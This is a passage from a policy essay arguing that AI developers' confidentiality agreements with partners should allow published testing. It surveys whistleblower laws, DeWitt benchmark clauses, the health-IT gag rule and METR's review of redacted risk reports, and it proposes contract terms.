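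Many American employers now state in their confidentiality agreements that the agreements do not prevent reports to regulators. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had required staff to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

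The rule could matter for Anthropic too, now that the public can buy its shares. If the company exaggerated a model's abilities to investors, an engineer at a partner firm could report it to the commission even if the firm's contract forbade it. The engineer could also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceeded $1 million. But the report would be confidential and a case can take years, so in the meantime it wouldn't help readers judge a claim about a new model.

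### Software licences that forbid published tests

Some database companies have explicitly banned customers from publishing test results for decades. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped write a benchmark that compared database programs, and Oracle's performed badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly complained to DeWitt's department. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied it. People in the industry call such terms DeWitt clauses.

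Researchers still test these products, but they often publish the results under labels such as "DBMS-X" instead of the product's name. Readers can learn that some commercial database is slow at a task but not which one, so they cannot use the results to check a particular company's claims.

Some companies have dropped their bans. Databricks, which sells data software, removed its own in 2021 and announced that competitors could benchmark its products if they allowed the same in return. At the time, it was arguing publicly with its rival Snowflake over which of them was faster. The ban had become a disadvantage, because a company looks bad if it wants customers to believe its benchmark but forbids them to repeat it.

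Courts can also strike down such terms. Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, told customers they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It objected when a trade magazine published an unfavourable comparison of firewalls. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the wording. The court ruled on the fairly narrow ground that the company had presented the restriction among "rules and regulations", which could mislead customers into thinking the law forbade reviews.

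The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to a federal rule in 2020 that stopped makers of certified medical-records software from restricting what users say about their experience of its usability, security and performance. Companies had to tell customers that they would not enforce existing contract terms that broke the rule. They could not restrict reports of patient-safety hazards to government agencies at all. The rule made it easier for hospitals to publish studies like Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis tool, which appeared in 2021.

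The health rule makes an exception for testing before a product goes on sale. A company can forbid people to disclose what they learned only through that testing, but it cannot use the exception to block discussion of the released product. If lawmakers copied the rule for AI without changing the exception, a developer could argue that a restricted preview is still a test, and so keep partners silent while nobody else can check its claims. A better rule would end the exception as soon as the developer uses the preview to make claims in public.

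### Legal protection for a partner's employees

An engineer at a bank might learn through Glasswing that Anthropic has misled the public about a dangerous flaw in a model. The engineer's protection for reporting this would depend on where they work, whom they tell and whether Anthropic has broken a law.

California's SB 53, the main American law written for frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It also bars them from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting such dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The law protects only the developer's own employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the bank's engineer could report a false statement but could not rely on SB 53 for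 protection from retaliation.

About six months before SB 53 took effect, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the governor, recommended clear whistleblower protections and safe harbours for third-party evaluators. A safe harbour is a promise in law that evaluators who follow certain rules will not face legal action for testing a product. SB 53 included a narrow form of the whistleblower protections but no safe harbour.

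The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, covers more people. It protects people who report a breach in their own organisation or in another they deal with through work, which can include the developer of a model their employer uses. They can report internally or to a public authority, and a contract cannot take these rights away. They can go to the press if an earlier report led to no proper action, or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

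The directive covers only breaches of EU law in particular areas, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act's own rules. The directive is more useful against concealment than against mild exaggeration, because a developer that conceals a serious incident it had to report may well have broken those rules, while one that presents a benchmark too flatteringly probably has not.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity covers a partner's engineers as well as the developer's staff. It does not cover talking to a reporter, and it does not stop an employer from firing the engineer.

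| Law | Does it protect a partner's engineer? | Whom the engineer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | — |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, for breaches of EU law that it covers | An internal channel, authorities and sometimes the public |
| US trade-secret immunity | From trade-secret claims only | Officials and lawyers, in confidence |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for possible securities violations | The commission |

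All four laws deal with individuals, whereas the confidentiality agreement in a programme like Glasswing binds the partner company. If the bank published a critical test under its own name, none of the laws would protect it from a breach-of-contract claim or from losing access. The laws mostly help people inform a government in private, and Amazon did that in June without needing them. A partner company needs permission in its contract to speak publicly.

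### Contract terms that would strengthen the check

A developer could give its partners permission to publish and lose little by it. The most useful term would let a partner publish the results of tests on its own systems, including negative ones, without asking for approval. It should mention performance explicitly, with examples such as false-alarm rates and comparisons with other models, so that a cautious lawyer does not have to guess whether "findings" includes them.

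The developer still has legitimate secrets to protect, and nobody benefits if a partner publishes an unpatched flaw. The contract could give the developer perhaps two weeks to object to a draft, only on listed grounds such as security. After that, the partner could publish. A fixed deadline matters because models change quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview within about four months, so after a three-month review the partner would be describing a nearly obsolete product.

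When the developer removes something, the partner or evaluator should be free to say so, describe roughly what is missing, and say whether its conclusions depend on it. For example, METR (2025) saw both the full and redacted versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and its review assessed the redactions as well as the argument. It found that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers who saw only the redacted report could therefore rely on METR's assessment of the redactions.

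That approach misses material that a company never included in its report. METR noted in its review of the February 2026 risk report that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether omitting that evidence was appropriate. Contracts should therefore let evaluators comment on missing evidence as well as on redactions.

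Partners also need some assurance that they will not lose access for speaking out. Anthropic could promise not to withdraw access over published criticism, and to give written reasons whenever it removes a partner. The first promise would be hard to enforce, since a developer can always find another reason to leave a firm out of the next programme. But a partner dropped soon after a critical post could at least publish the stated reasons so others could judge them.

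A competitor might abuse these freedoms. Google or Microsoft could publish an unfair test of Anthropic's model to help its own sales. The contract could require partners to publish their methods and let the developer reply alongside the results, so readers could discount a bad test. Databricks and Snowflake argued over their benchmarks in public like this, and customers learned more from the argument than they could have while both companies banned such tests.

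Developers should publish the confidentiality terms. In the first weeks of Glasswing, readers drew conclusions from the partners' silence without knowing that a contract restricted what partners could share. If the clause had been public on launch day, readers would have known to give that silence very little weight.
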